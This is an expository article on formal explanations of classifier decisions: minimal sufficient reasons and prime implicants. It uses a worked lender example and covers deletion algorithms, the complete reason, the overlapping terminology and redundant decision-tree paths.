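# Minimal sufficient reasons and prime-implicant explanations of classifier decisions

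## Classifier decisions, sufficient conditions and idle features

A classifier is a function that takes a description of something and returns one of a fixed list of classes. A bank's classifier, for example, takes a loan application and returns "approve" or "reject". Most classifiers in use today are produced by machine learning, and the people affected by a decision usually cannot tell why their case was put in one class rather than another. One way to explain the decision is to give a minimal sufficient reason, also called a prime-implicant explanation. This is a set of features whose values in the input guarantee the class whatever the other features are, and removing any feature from the set would break the guarantee.

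The idea belongs to a field called formal explainability. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, traces the recent work to two research teams that independently sought a rigorous alternative to the popular explanation tools. Those tools mostly sample a classifier's inputs and report which features seem important. They don't guarantee that every input matching the explanation gets the same decision, and Marques-Silva mentions a case in which the explanation of a declined bank loan also fitted an application that the bank approved. An explanation with this guarantee can still include features the decision doesn't need, which is why it is also required to be minimal.

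### A lender's rule

Suppose a lender's classifier receives four yes-or-no features of each applicant: whether the applicant is employed (E), has a high salary (S), has high savings (V), and pays the higher tax rate (T). It approves an employed applicant if salary is high and an unemployed applicant if savings are high. It rejects everyone else. As a formula,

$$f(E,S,V,T) = (E \wedge S) \vee (\neg E \wedge V),$$

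where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". The tax rate is on the application form but not in the formula. One applicant has all four features true, and the classifier approves her, because she is employed and her salary is high.

The *instance* is the particular input whose classification we want to explain, here the applicant with E, S, V and T all true. The *feature space* is the set of all combinations of feature values. In general, each feature $i$ has its own domain $D_i$ of possible values, and the feature space is the product $D_1 \times D_2 \times \dots \times D_m$. The lender's feature space contains $2^4 = 16$ possible applicants, of whom the classifier approves eight. Some of the sixteen are odd, such as unemployed applicants with high salaries and high earners who don't pay the higher rate of tax. Perhaps nobody like that will ever apply, but a guarantee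 over the whole feature space has to hold for them too.

"Why did the classifier approve this applicant?" can be a request for several kinds of explanation. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical journal that lets a machine-learning system reject papers, and an author who demands to know why. The editor could list the changes that would have got the paper accepted, or give the acceptance rate for papers that resemble it in some respect. The editor could also reply that the paper runs to more than 10 pages in type smaller than 11 points, and that the system rejects every such paper regardless of content. Only this last reply gives a condition that was enough for the decision, which is the kind of explanation minimal sufficient reasons provide.

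### Sufficient sets

Call a set of features *sufficient* if holding those features at the instance's values fixes the output over the whole feature space. Write $\mathbf{v}$ for the instance, $c$ for its class, $\kappa$ for the classifier and $\mathbb{F}$ for the feature space. Then a set $X$ of features is sufficient when

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c.$$

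That is, every input that agrees with the instance on the features in $X$ gets the same class as the instance. Terms vary by author. Marques-Silva calls such a set a weak abductive explanation, "abductive" because the reasoning runs from an outcome back to conditions that would entail it. Barceló and colleagues call it a sufficient reason, whether or not it is minimal, while some other authors reserve that term for minimal sets.

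The definition also allows features with more than two values. One of Marques-Silva's examples is a short list of rules that decides whether an animal is a dolphin from its gills, teeth, beak and length. Length has three possible values and the other features have two each, so the feature space has $2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 = 24$ points. The instance has no gills, few teeth, a beak and a length of 5, and the rules classify it as a dolphin. If we fix "no gills" and "length 5" and let teeth and beak vary, the rules classify all four resulting animals as dolphins, so gills and length form a sufficient set.

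For the lender's applicant, {E,S} is sufficient because the lender approves anyone employed with a high salary. {S,V} is also sufficient, even though no clause of the rule mentions salary and savings together. Anyone with both qualifies through salary if employed and through savings if unemployed. Fixing more features only leaves fewer inputs to check, so every set that contains {E,S} or {S,V} is sufficient as well. In total, six of the sixteen subsets of {E,S,V,T} are sufficient.

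The other ten fail, and two rejected applicants are enough to prove it. Take someone just like the instance except that her salary is low. The classifier rejects her, and she agrees with the instance on E, V and T, so none of the eight subsets that lack S is sufficient. That leaves {S} and {S,T}. An unemployed applicant with a high salary, low savings and the higher tax rate agrees with the instance on both S and T, and the classifier rejects her too. (She is one of the odd cases. If the lender could be certain that no unemployed person has a high salary, {S} by itself would pass.)

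### The explainer that returns everything

One of the six sets is {E,S,V,T}, the whole input. Barceló and colleagues observe that an instance is a sufficient reason for itself under any classifier, because the only input that agrees with it on every feature is the instance itself.

An explainer that returns every feature of the input is never wrong. If an applicant asks why the bank approved her loan, the explanation is that she is employed, has a high salary, has high savings and pays the higher tax rate, and that anyone with all of these features gets approval. This is true, but it would also be true if the bank approved applicants by tax rate alone, or approved everybody. The explainer doesn't need access to the classifier, so its output can't tell the applicant anything about how the classifier works beyond the decision she already knows.

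Sufficiency alone doesn't show that an explanation is good. The whole input would pass a test that checked explanations only for correctness, but its guarantee covers fewer inputs than that of {E,S}. With $n$ yes-or-no features, a set of $k$ features covers $2^{n-k}$ inputs, so the whole input covers one applicant and {E,S} covers four. The gap widens quickly as features are added. With 30 features, the full list covers one input out of about a billion, while a sufficient set of five covers more than 33 million. Barceló and colleagues likewise say that a sufficient reason gives more information about a decision when it fixes fewer features.

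### Idle features

A member of a sufficient set is *idle* if the set remains sufficient without it. Here are the lender's six sets again, with the number of possible applicants each covers.

| Sufficient set | Applicants covered | Idle features |
|---|---|---|
| {E,S} | 4 | none |
| {S,V} | 4 | none |
| {E,S,V} | 2 | E, V |
| {E,S,T} | 2 | T |
| {S,V,T} | 2 | T |
| {E,S,V,T} | 1 | E, V, T |

In the full set, three of the four features are idle, but not all in the same way. T is idle in every sufficient set that contains it. V is idle when the set also contains E and S, because an employed applicant with a high salary doesn't need savings. In {S,V}, however, V is not idle, because the savings are needed to cover the case where the applicant is unemployed. Whether a feature is idle therefore depends on the set, so the statement "savings are idle" is incomplete unless it specifies the set.

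It also follows that removing all of a set's idle features at once can leave a set that is no longer sufficient. E and V are each idle in {E,S,V}, but removing both leaves {S}, which does not guarantee the decision, so only one of them can be removed.

A feature that is idle in every sufficient set for one decision may still affect the classifier's other decisions. T is idle in every sufficient set, and the classifier does ignore it. But suppose a different applicant is employed, with a high salary and *low* savings. Her approval rests only on {E,S}, so V is idle in every one of her sufficient sets that contains it, although the classifier uses savings when it assesses unemployed applicants.

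Idle features like the useless box on the lender's form also occur in learned classifiers, including those with a reputation for being readable. Marques-Silva gives the example of a small decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions, produced by a tool designed to learn sparse trees. One position follows a branch that tests all five of the tree's features, but two of those tests are enough to determine the class. A reader would naturally take the whole branch as the explanation, including the three idle tests.

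### Hexed salt and birth-control pills

Philosophers of science encountered idle conditions long before people began explaining classifiers. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from particular facts and general laws. On this view, an explanation shows that the event was to be expected. A sufficient set similarly shows that a decision was to be expected, with the classifier in place of the laws.

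However, one can expect an event on absurd grounds. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, gives two examples that have become standard. The first, which he credits to Henry Kyburg, concerns a sample of table salt on which someone has cast a dissolving spell. All samples of table salt under a dissolving spell dissolve in water, so this one does. In Salmon's own example, John Jones regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills. Every man who regularly takes birth-control pills avoids pregnancy, so Jones avoided it. Both arguments are valid and, as far as anyone can tell, their premises are true. But the spell and the pills are irrelevant, because salt dissolves in water without a spell and men don't become pregnant whether or not they take pills.

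Forbidding superfluous premises doesn't rule out these examples. Hempel's conditions already required the general law to be essential to the argument, and the examples meet that requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* stresses, in its discussion of the pills, that the argument is sound and the law is an essential premise in it. Likewise, the conclusion about the salt no longer follows if either "all hexed salt dissolves" or "this is hexed salt" is deleted. The hex is an idle conjunct, a condition inside both premises rather than a premise of its own, so the way to expose it is to remove the word "hexed" from both at once. The remaining premises, that all salt dissolves and that this is salt, are still true and still enough for the conclusion.

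Dropping a feature from a sufficient set is the same double deletion, since the feature disappears from both the general rule and the description of the applicant. "Everyone with E, S, V and T gets approval, and this applicant has all four" becomes "everyone with E, S and V gets approval, and this applicant has all three". The classifier case is cleaner because a finite, though sometimes gigantic, table of inputs settles whether E, S and V still guarantee approval, whereas knowing that unhexed salt dissolves takes some chemistry.

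Salmon's related remedy was to place the event in the broadest class that is *homogeneous* for the outcome, meaning that no further division of the class changes how often the outcome occurs. All samples of table salt dissolve, so they already form such a class, and splitting them into hexed and unhexed samples only narrows it. Salmon wanted a theory of statistical explanation and his classes need not make the outcome certain, so the match with classifiers is only partial. It is close when the outcome is certain, because the inputs that agree with a sufficient set all get the same decision and so form a homogeneous class, which becomes broader each time an idle feature is removed from the set. Salmon also conceded that an event can belong to two equally broad homogeneous classes. The lender's applicant belongs to two such classes, one picked out by {E,S} and the other by {S,V}, each containing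 four possible applicants.

### What to keep

The formal literature counts a sufficient set as an explanation only if no feature can be dropped without losing sufficiency. This rules out an explainer that returns every feature, except when every feature is needed. It also removes T from all the applicant's explanations, leaving {E,S} and {S,V}.

Even with four features and a one-line rule, this decision has two minimal sufficient reasons, {E,S} and {S,V}, which raises the question of how many a decision can have. Each fully answers "why this class?", so a reader who sees only {E,S} might never suspect that {S,V} exists. Finding them also gets harder as features are added. A person can check sixteen subsets by hand, but each new feature doubles both the number of subsets and the number of inputs over which a guarantee must hold. How hard the search becomes depends a great deal on the kind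 of classifier.

The philosophical examples mainly raise the question of whether the surviving features make a difference to the outcome. In *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, Hitchcock (1995) notes that people's judgements about the hex and the pills closely follow what would have happened otherwise: the salt would have dissolved without the spell, and Jones would have avoided pregnancy without the pills. He claims only that a successful account of relevance should make it look roughly like this kind of dependence, not that the two are identical. They agree for the hex and the tax rate, but employment is harder. It belongs to {E,S}, which is not sufficient without it, yet if this applicant had been unemployed and otherwise the same, the lender would still have approved her because of her savings.

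## The definition of a minimal sufficient reason

As before, let $\mathbf{v}$ be the instance and $c$ its class, and write $\mathbb{F}_X$ for the set of inputs that agree with $\mathbf{v}$ on every feature in $X$. The set $X$ is sufficient if every input in $\mathbb{F}_X$ has class $c$. It is a *minimal sufficient reason* if it is sufficient and no proper subset of it is.

A sufficient reason is minimal if no smaller set of features within it is also sufficient. The same decision can have one minimal sufficient reason with two features and another with three, so a minimal sufficient reason isn't always a *smallest* one, which has the fewest features of any. If a classifier puts every input in one class, the empty set is sufficient and nothing needs explaining, so *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) excludes constant classifiers from the start.

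### Removing one feature at a time

A minimal sufficient reason has no sufficient proper subset. To check this for a sufficient set, it is enough to look for idle features by removing one feature at a time. This works because sufficiency is *monotone*, meaning that adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. If any proper subset is sufficient, then removing some single feature from the full set also leaves a sufficient set.

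To prove this, suppose $X$ is sufficient and $X \subseteq Y$. Any input that agrees with $\mathbf{v}$ on $Y$ also agrees with it on $X$, so $\mathbb{F}_Y \subseteq \mathbb{F}_X$. Every input in $\mathbb{F}_X$ has class $c$, so every input in $\mathbb{F}_Y$ does too, which makes $Y$ sufficient.

Suppose $X$ is sufficient and has no idle feature, so that $X \setminus \{i\}$ is not sufficient for any $i$ in $X$. Any proper subset $Z$ lacks at least one feature $i$ of $X$, so $Z \subseteq X \setminus \{i\}$. If $Z$ were sufficient, then by monotonicity $X \setminus \{i\}$ would be too, which contradicts the assumption. So $X$ is minimal. For a sufficient set of 20 features, we can therefore test minimality with 20 checks instead of checking all 1,048,575 proper subsets. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, include the single-feature check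 in their definition.

The shortcut requires a strict guarantee. Marques-Silva points out that monotonicity fails for explanations that only make the class probable, and the lender's rule provides an example. Suppose all sixteen possible applicants are equally likely, and a set passes if the lender approves at least 70% of the applicants who match the instance on it. Then {V} passes, since the lender approves six of the eight applicants with high savings. But adding another true fact about the applicant, E, makes the set fail, because the lender approves employed applicants with high savings only if their salary is also high, which is the case for half of them.

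### Prime implicants

The name "prime-implicant explanation" comes from Boolean logic. A *literal* is a yes-or-no variable or its negation, such as $E$ or $\neg E$. A *term* is a conjunction of literals that doesn't contradict itself, such as $\neg E \wedge V$. A term is an *implicant* of a formula if the formula is true whenever the term is. An implicant is a *prime implicant* if removing any of its literals would stop it from being an implicant. For the lender's approval formula, $E \wedge S \wedge T$ is an implicant but not a prime one, because $E \wedge S$ is also an implicant.

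Listing all the prime implicants takes a little more than reading the formula. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, describe a method based on the *consensus* rule, which derives the term $\delta_1 \wedge \delta_2$ from the terms $A \wedge \delta_1$ and $\neg A \wedge \delta_2$. The lender's rule starts us off with $E \wedge S$ and $\neg E \wedge V$. These disagree about E, so consensus yields $S \wedge V$. One repeats this until nothing new appears and then discards any term that contains a shorter one. Here nothing more appears and there is nothing to discard, so approval has three prime implicants:

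$$E \wedge S, \qquad S \wedge V, \qquad \neg E \wedge V.$$

Given an instance, every set of features corresponds to a term, the conjunction of the instance's values for those features. For the applicant with everything true, {E,S} corresponds to $E \wedge S$. For an unemployed applicant with a low salary, the same set corresponds to $\neg E \wedge \neg S$. If the lender approved the instance, a set is sufficient exactly when its term is an implicant of the approval formula $f$. Removing a feature from the set removes a literal from the term, so a sufficient set is minimal exactly when its term is prime. Conversely, every prime implicant consistent with the instance corresponds to a set of features, because the instance has a value for every feature and the implicant can therefore contain only the instance's own literals. The minimal sufficient reasons for an approval are therefore the prime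 implicants of $f$ that are true of the applicant.

Two of the three prime implicants are true of the lender's applicant, which gives {E,S} and {S,V}. The third, $\neg E \wedge V$, guarantees approval for an unemployed applicant with high savings, but she is employed, so it can't be a reason for her approval.

The lender's rule is written with only two prime implicants, $E \wedge S$ and $\neg E \wedge V$. They cover all eight approved applicants, so anyone who wanted a short formula would leave out $S \wedge V$ as redundant. But someone who read this applicant's reasons off the rule would find {E,S} and miss {S,V}. Darwiche and Hirth warn that a set of prime implicants equivalent to the whole formula can be useful for computation and still leave explanations incomplete.

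For a rejection, we use the prime implicants of $\neg f$. Liu and Lorini give the example of a biased lender that accepts applicants exactly when they are employed and are either male or property owners. Alice is employed, female and does not own property, so the classifier rejects her. Rejection has two prime implicants, "not employed" and "not male and not an owner". Only the second is true of Alice, so it is the only minimal sufficient reason for her rejection.

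### The deletion procedure

Monotonicity also makes a minimal sufficient reason simple to find. The procedure starts with the whole instance, which is always sufficient, then goes through the features in any order and drops each one if the set remains sufficient without it. Testing this requires an *oracle*, a solver that determines whether any input matching the fixed features gets a different class. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) gives this procedure, which calls the oracle once per feature.

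With the lender's applicant, trying T, V, S and E in that order gives a different answer from trying T, E, S and V.

| Order | Feature tried | Set without it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, V, S, E | T | {E,S,V} | sufficient, drop T |
| | V | {E,S} | sufficient, drop V |
| | S | {E} | not sufficient, keep S |
| | E | {S} | not sufficient, keep E |
| T, E, S, V | T | {E,S,V} | sufficient, drop T |
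| | E | {S,V} | sufficient, drop E |
| | S | {V} | not sufficient, keep S |
| | V | {S} | not sufficient, keep V |

The top run ends with {E,S} and the other with {S,V}. The two rejected applicants described earlier account for every "not sufficient" in the table.

One pass is enough, even though the set can keep shrinking after the procedure decides to keep a feature. Suppose the procedure kept feature $i$ because the current set was not sufficient without it. The final set is a subset of that earlier set, so if the final set were sufficient without $i$, the earlier set would be too, by monotonicity. This would contradict the oracle's earlier answer.

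For this applicant, the procedure always drops T and keeps S, and it drops whichever of E and V it tries first. Of the 24 possible orders, twelve therefore end with {E,S} and twelve with {S,V}. Every minimal sufficient reason can be reached by some order, because if the procedure first tries all the features outside that reason, it will drop each of them. Two equally correct explainers that use different fixed orders can therefore report different reasons for the same decision.

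The procedure also proves that every decision has at least one minimal sufficient reason if there are finitely many features, as in a lender's classifier. Liu and Lorini note that this can fail when there are infinitely many. For example, suppose a classifier answers yes exactly when infinitely many of its features are true, and all of them are true in the instance. A set of these features then guarantees a yes only if it is infinite. Removing any one feature leaves the set infinite and still sufficient, so no sufficient set is minimal.

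### Where the definition came from

Two groups arrived at the definition within about a year of each other. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) study classifiers that compute a probability and output yes if it passes a threshold. Although such a classifier computes with numbers, it is a function from feature values to yes or no when the features are discrete. Shih and colleagues compile that function into a decision diagram, a graph of questions that one follows to a decision, and compute explanations from the diagram.

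They propose two kinds. A *minimum-cardinality explanation* of an approval leaves the instance's false features alone and switches as many of its true features to false as it can without losing the approval. The features that remain true are the ones responsible. A *PI-explanation* is a minimal sufficient reason. Their example is a university that admits students on work experience, being a first-time applicant, the entrance exam and grades. A student with all four gets in. The only minimum-cardinality explanation keeps work experience and grades, meaning that the university would still have admitted her if she had failed the exam and had applied before. She has three PI-explanations:

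- work experience and grades;
- work experience, first-time application and exam;
- first-time application, exam and grades.

All three sets are minimal, although one is shorter than the others. If the deletion procedure tests grades first, it drops them and ends with the second set on the list, so it doesn't always find a smallest reason.

In the university's classifier, changing a feature from false to true never turns an admission into a rejection, and Shih and colleagues prove that for such classifiers the minimum-cardinality explanations coincide with the shortest PI-explanations. The two differ for the lender's classifier, which approves an unemployed applicant with a low salary and high savings but would reject her if she found a job at the same salary. If we start from the applicant with every feature true and switch off employment, salary and the higher tax rate, the lender still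 approves her because of her savings. The minimum-cardinality explanation is therefore savings alone, {V}. But {V} isn't sufficient, because the lender rejects any employed applicant with high savings and a low salary. A minimum-cardinality explanation only describes one hypothetical applicant who would also have succeeded with the other features switched off, whereas a PI-explanation has to hold whatever values the other features take.

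That guarantee makes explanations longer. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a member of Congress as a Republican or a Democrat from 16 votes. For one Republican, the minimum-cardinality explanations list three yes-votes each, while even the shortest PI-explanations list nine votes.

In a conference paper from early 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues started from logic-based abduction instead. An abduction problem consists of a background theory, a list of hypotheses and an observation. The goal is to find a set of these hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the observation. To explain a classifier's decision, they use the classifier, written as logical constraints, as the theory. The hypotheses are the instance's feature values ("salary is high", "savings are high"), and the observation is the class.

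Any selection of the instance's feature values is consistent with the theory, because the instance has all those values and the classifier assigns it a class. The only remaining requirement is entailment: if $F$ encodes the classifier, $P$ states the prediction and $C$ is a conjunction of feature values, then $C \wedge F$ must entail $P$. This is equivalent to $C$ entailing $F \rightarrow P$, so a minimal explanation is a prime implicant of $F \rightarrow P$ whose literals all come from the instance.

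The two definitions are equivalent, as Marques-Silva says, and he describes them as independent proposals. Ignatiev and colleagues were motivated by two objections to Shih and colleagues' method: a compiled diagram can be exponentially large, and the method was specific to one family of classifiers. Their own method applies to any model that can be written as constraints for a suitable solver, including neural networks. It also doesn't need yes-or-no features, since a literal can be an equation such as "length = 5".

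### The complete reason

A single minimal sufficient reason leaves out the others. Darwiche and Hirth define the *complete reason* for a decision as the disjunction of all its minimal sufficient reasons. For the lender's applicant it is

$$(E \wedge S) \vee (S \wedge V) \;=\; S \wedge (E \vee V).$$

That is, she has a high salary, and she is employed or has high savings. The formula no longer includes the tax rate, and it shows that a high salary is part of both reasons, while employment and high savings are alternatives.

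Their main theorem is that the prime implicants of the complete reason are exactly the minimal sufficient reasons, so combining the reasons into one formula loses nothing. The lender's own rule doesn't list all its prime implicants, since $S \wedge V$ had to be derived by consensus. Consensus needs a literal in one term and its negation in another. It never applies to the reasons for a single decision, because they all consist of values of the same instance, and an instance can't be both employed and unemployed. No minimal reason contains another, either, so the list of minimal reasons is already the full list of prime implicants, with nothing to discard.

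The complete reason explains one decision, not the whole classifier. The lender also approves an unemployed applicant with a low salary and high savings, although she doesn't satisfy $S \wedge (E \vee V)$. Darwiche and Hirth prove that, in such a case, none of the reasons for the new applicant's approval is true of the original applicant. Here the only reason for the new applicant's approval is $\neg E \wedge V$, which is false of the original applicant, who has a job.

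They also use the complete reason to define when "because" is correct. A decision is made because of some property only if that property is the complete reason, which happens only when there is a single minimal sufficient reason. By this standard, it is wrong to say that the lender approved the applicant because she is employed and has a high salary, since {E,S} is one reason and {S,V} is another. This is stricter than ordinary speech, where people often give one of several reasons after "because", but it stops an explainer from presenting one reason as the only one.

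### Rival names

The literature has too many names for minimal sufficient reasons, and one of those names has two meanings. Darwiche and Hirth call a minimal sufficient reason a "sufficient reason". Their longer treatment, *On the (Complete) Reasons Behind Decisions* (2022), gives "PI-explanation" and "abductive explanation" as other names for the same notion. They credit the theory of prime implicants to Quine and McCluskey's work in the 1950s.

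Barceló and colleagues don't require a "sufficient reason" to be minimal, and they call one with the fewest features a "minimum sufficient reason". *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) also defines a sufficient reason without minimality, which it treats as an optional further guarantee.

| Name | Used by | Meaning | For the lender's applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak abductive explanation | Marques-Silva | sufficient set | six sets |
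| Sufficient reason | Barceló and colleagues | sufficient set | six sets |
| Sufficient reason | Darwiche and Hirth | minimal sufficient reason | {E,S} and {S,V} |
| PI-explanation | Shih and colleagues | minimal sufficient reason | {E,S} and {S,V} |
| Abductive explanation (AXp) | Marques-Silva | minimal sufficient reason | {E,S} and {S,V} |
| Minimum sufficient reason | Barceló and colleagues | smallest sufficient reason | {E,S} and {S,V} |

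The confusion affects what can be said about the tax rate, T. "T belongs to no sufficient reason" is true under Darwiche and Hirth's definition but false under that of Barceló and colleagues, which counts {E,S,T} as a sufficient reason. It also affects computation, because the whole input is a sufficient reason in the looser sense, so finding one is trivial.

### Is it really abduction?

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, object to the name "abductive explanation". They write that it misuses the word "abduction", because abduction in general isn't restricted to the values of a sample. Their objection to the word reflects a more substantial one about what such explanations can express.

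A set of features fixed at the instance's values can't express that other values would give the same output. In a small example from Ignatiev and colleagues, a model takes two integers and returns 2 if both are zero or less, and 1 otherwise. For the instance (3, 2), the output 1 has two minimal explanations, one that the first integer is 3 and the other that the second integer is 2. Both are correct, but any positive value for either integer would also have been enough.

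Labbaf and colleagues propose *space explanations* instead. A space explanation of a class is any logical formula $\varphi$ that guarantees the class for every input satisfying it. The formula can contain inequalities and relate features to each other. In *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tiny neural network whose three inputs each range from 0 to 4. For the instance (1, 1, 3), a minimal sufficient reason fixes $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3 = 3$ and leaves $x_2$ free, so it covers a line segment, which has no volume. The formula $x_1 + x_3 \geq 4$ guarantees the same class and covers a solid prism. They treat abduction as allowing any formula that entails the observation, with feature subsets as a special case.

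Marques-Silva calls the doubt a "disconcerting qualm" and answers it by stating the abduction problem explicitly. For each feature $i$ he introduces a hypothesis $h_i$, which is true when the feature has the instance's value. The observation $o$ is true when the output equals the instance's class, and the background theory $R$ encodes the classifier together with these definitions. In a standard formulation of logic-based abduction from 1995, a set $X$ of hypotheses is an explanation if $R \cup X$ is consistent and entails $o$. Here $R \cup X$ is consistent because the instance satisfies it, and it entails $o$ exactly when the feature values in $X$ are sufficient for the class. So abductive explanations are solutions to an abduction problem that are also required to be minimal.

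This reply seems right about the word. The standard problem includes a list of permitted hypotheses, and that list may contain only the instance's values. But the reply doesn't answer the other complaint, because a different choice of list would allow more general explanations. Marques-Silva wouldn't deny this, since he mentions several extensions that replace "equals" with other relations.

More general explanations can also be longer or less specific to the decision being explained. On a network that predicts heart-attack risk from 13 features, Labbaf and colleagues found that minimal abductive explanations fixed about eight features on average. Their more general formulas fixed none but contained about 51 inequalities each, which an exhaustive simplification reduced to roughly four to six. The most general space explanation of a class is the classifier's complete rule for that class. For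 the lender's applicant, {E,S} covers four possible applicants, the complete reason $S \wedge (E \vee V)$ covers six, and the whole approval rule covers all eight whom the lender approves. The rule is a valid space explanation of her approval, but it only restates which applicants the lender approves.

### Numerical outputs

Some models return a number rather than a class, such as a credit limit or a price. Marques-Silva notes that the core concepts adapt easily to these regression models. Requiring exactly the same number would usually be too strict, so the natural change is to replace "same class" with a test of whether two outputs are similar. If $\rho$ is the model and $\delta$ a tolerance, then $X$ is sufficient when

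$$|\rho(\mathbf{x}) - \rho(\mathbf{v})| \leq \delta \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}_X.$$

This turns the model into a classifier with two classes, "similar to the instance's output" and "not similar". The proof of monotonicity and the deletion procedure still apply without changes.

However, the reasons now depend on the tolerance. Suppose the lender gives approved applicants a credit limit of 10,000, plus 200 if they pay the higher tax rate, and gives rejected applicants nothing. Our applicant gets 10,200. With a tolerance of 500, her minimal sufficient reasons are still {E,S} and {S,V}, because the extra 200 doesn't count as a difference. With a tolerance of 100, it does, so the reasons become {E,S,T} and {S,V,T} and the tax rate is no longer idle.

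## What minimality removes from rules, tree paths and heuristic explanations

A decision tree classifies an input by testing one feature at a time, and each result determines which test comes next. Every path from the first test to a class is an if-then rule, and people usually take an input's path as the explanation of its class. The features on a path form a sufficient set, because any input with the same test results reaches the same class, but some of those features may not be needed to guarantee that class.

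### Idle tests on a tree path

Suppose the lender turns its rule into a tree that tests savings first and employment next, and tests salary only if the applicant is employed. This tree has six paths.

| Path | Decision | Idle features |
|---|---|---|
| high savings, employed, high salary | approve | V or E, but not both |
| high savings, employed, low salary | reject | V |
| high savings, unemployed | approve | none |
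| low savings, employed, high salary | approve | V |
| low savings, employed, low salary | reject | V or E, but not both |
| low savings, unemployed | reject | none |

The lender's applicant follows the top path, so her explanation would be that she has high savings (V), a job (E) and a high salary (S). Dropping savings leaves {E,S}, and dropping employment leaves {S,V}. The tree tests savings first, so the result appears on every employed applicant's path, although savings only matter for unemployed applicants.

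The paths that end in a different class show which features are idle. A set of features is sufficient if its fixed values fail at least one test on each of those paths. In this tree, three paths lead to rejection, and fixing the applicant's high salary rules out the two that require a low salary. The third requires low savings and unemployment, so fixing either her savings or her job rules it out. A computer can check this quickly even for a large tree.

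*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) calls a path *explanation-redundant* if it is not a minimal sufficient reason. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) gives the example of a textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a post. The tree predicts "skips" for long posts and "reads" for short posts that start a new thread. For short follow-ups, it predicts "reads" if the author is known and "skips" otherwise. A short follow-up by a known author therefore follows a path with three tests, but its length and author are enough to explain the prediction, which would be the same if the post started a new thread.

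A tree may also have no redundant paths. If the lender's tree tests employment first, then salary for employed applicants and savings for unemployed ones, it has four paths, and none contains a redundant feature. The applicant's path is now exactly {E,S}, but it still doesn't show that {S,V} is another reason for her approval, because it never tests savings.

### How large the surplus can be

The employment-first tree is smaller than the savings-first tree, so one might hope to avoid idle tests by learning the smallest possible tree. Izza and colleagues prove that this doesn't work in general. Suppose a different lender approves anyone who can offer at least one of $m$ kinds of security:

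$$f(x_1,\dots,x_m) = x_1 \vee x_2 \vee \dots \vee x_m.$$

Whichever kind of security the tree tests first, "yes" means approval and "no" leaves the same problem with $m-1$ kinds. The same is true of every later test, so the tree must be a chain. An applicant who can offer only the last kind follows a path of $m$ tests, which lists the $m-1$ kinds she lacks and the one she has. The last kind alone is enough for approval, so with 20 kinds, 19 of the 20 features on her path are unnecessary. The number of unnecessary features grows without limit as $m$ increases. This holds for every tree that represents the function exactly and never tests a feature whose value is already known.

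This result concerns the worst path. Only one of the $2^m$ possible applicants follows the path with $m$ tests, while half of the applicants reach a decision after a single test. Whether redundancy matters in practice depends on how many paths have redundant features and how many inputs follow those paths.

Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with two learning tools, Interpretable AI (IAI) and Incremental Tree Induction (ITI). IAI is designed to produce readable trees, and they limited its trees to a depth of six. They ran ITI with pruning to keep its trees shallow. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the IAI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees were redundant. These paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of the feature space, respectively.

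Individual trees differ widely from these averages. In the IAI tree for a dataset about cars, 86% of the 22 paths were redundant. The redundant paths covered 89% of the feature space, and on average 45% of the features on them were idle. In a tree for recognising handwritten digits, none of the 61 paths was redundant. Coverage is a share of all possible inputs, so the share of real cases that would get a redundant explanation could be higher or lower.

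Some of the longest paths were in deep ITI trees. One path for a thyroid dataset had 40 tests, while its minimal reasons had five or six features. Part of this gap is probably due to repetition, since ITI often tests the same feature several times on one path.

Redundancy also occurs in small trees that people chose as good examples. Izza and colleagues list 24 trees from textbooks and articles, and every one has at least one redundant path. They also examined four published trees from OSDT and GOSDT, tools that search for optimal sparse trees. Each tree had only five to nine paths, but between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. One of these four trees is the tic-tac-toe tree described earlier, in which two of five tests were enough.

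Removing redundant features from the paths took an average of 0.06 seconds per IAI tree, compared with 70 seconds to train one. There is therefore little practical reason to show people the unreduced path.

### Do interpretable models need explaining?

Izza and colleagues go further, writing that if interpretability means that explanations are short, decision trees "ought not be deemed interpretable". Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, likewise argue that even optimal trees need formal explanations. They oppose a view whose best-known advocate is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. She argues that for high-stakes decisions we should use models that people can inspect, such as small trees, rather than opaque models that we try to explain afterwards.

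Rudin also co-wrote a response to the redundancy problem, *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025). She and her coauthors accept that paths often contain unnecessary features and credit Izza and colleagues with showing it. They replace the tree's paths with a logical formula that makes the same decisions.

They join all the paths that lead to approval with "or", then simplify the result to a shortest formula of that form. They do the same for rejection. They simplify with the Quine–McCluskey method from the 1950s, which lists all the prime implicants and then selects a smallest set of them that covers every approved input. Any term of the formula that is true of an approved applicant explains the approval, and it has no unnecessary conditions because each term is a prime implicant.

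Both of the lender's trees turn back into its original rule,

$$(E \wedge S) \vee (\neg E \wedge V),$$

which no longer depends on which feature the tree tests first. McTavish and colleagues call two trees *predictively equivalent* if they classify every input identically, and they found many such trees in practice. For a dataset on re-arrests, they collected all the trees of limited depth that were nearly as good as the best one. There were 12,785 on average, but these represented only 2,135 different classifiers.

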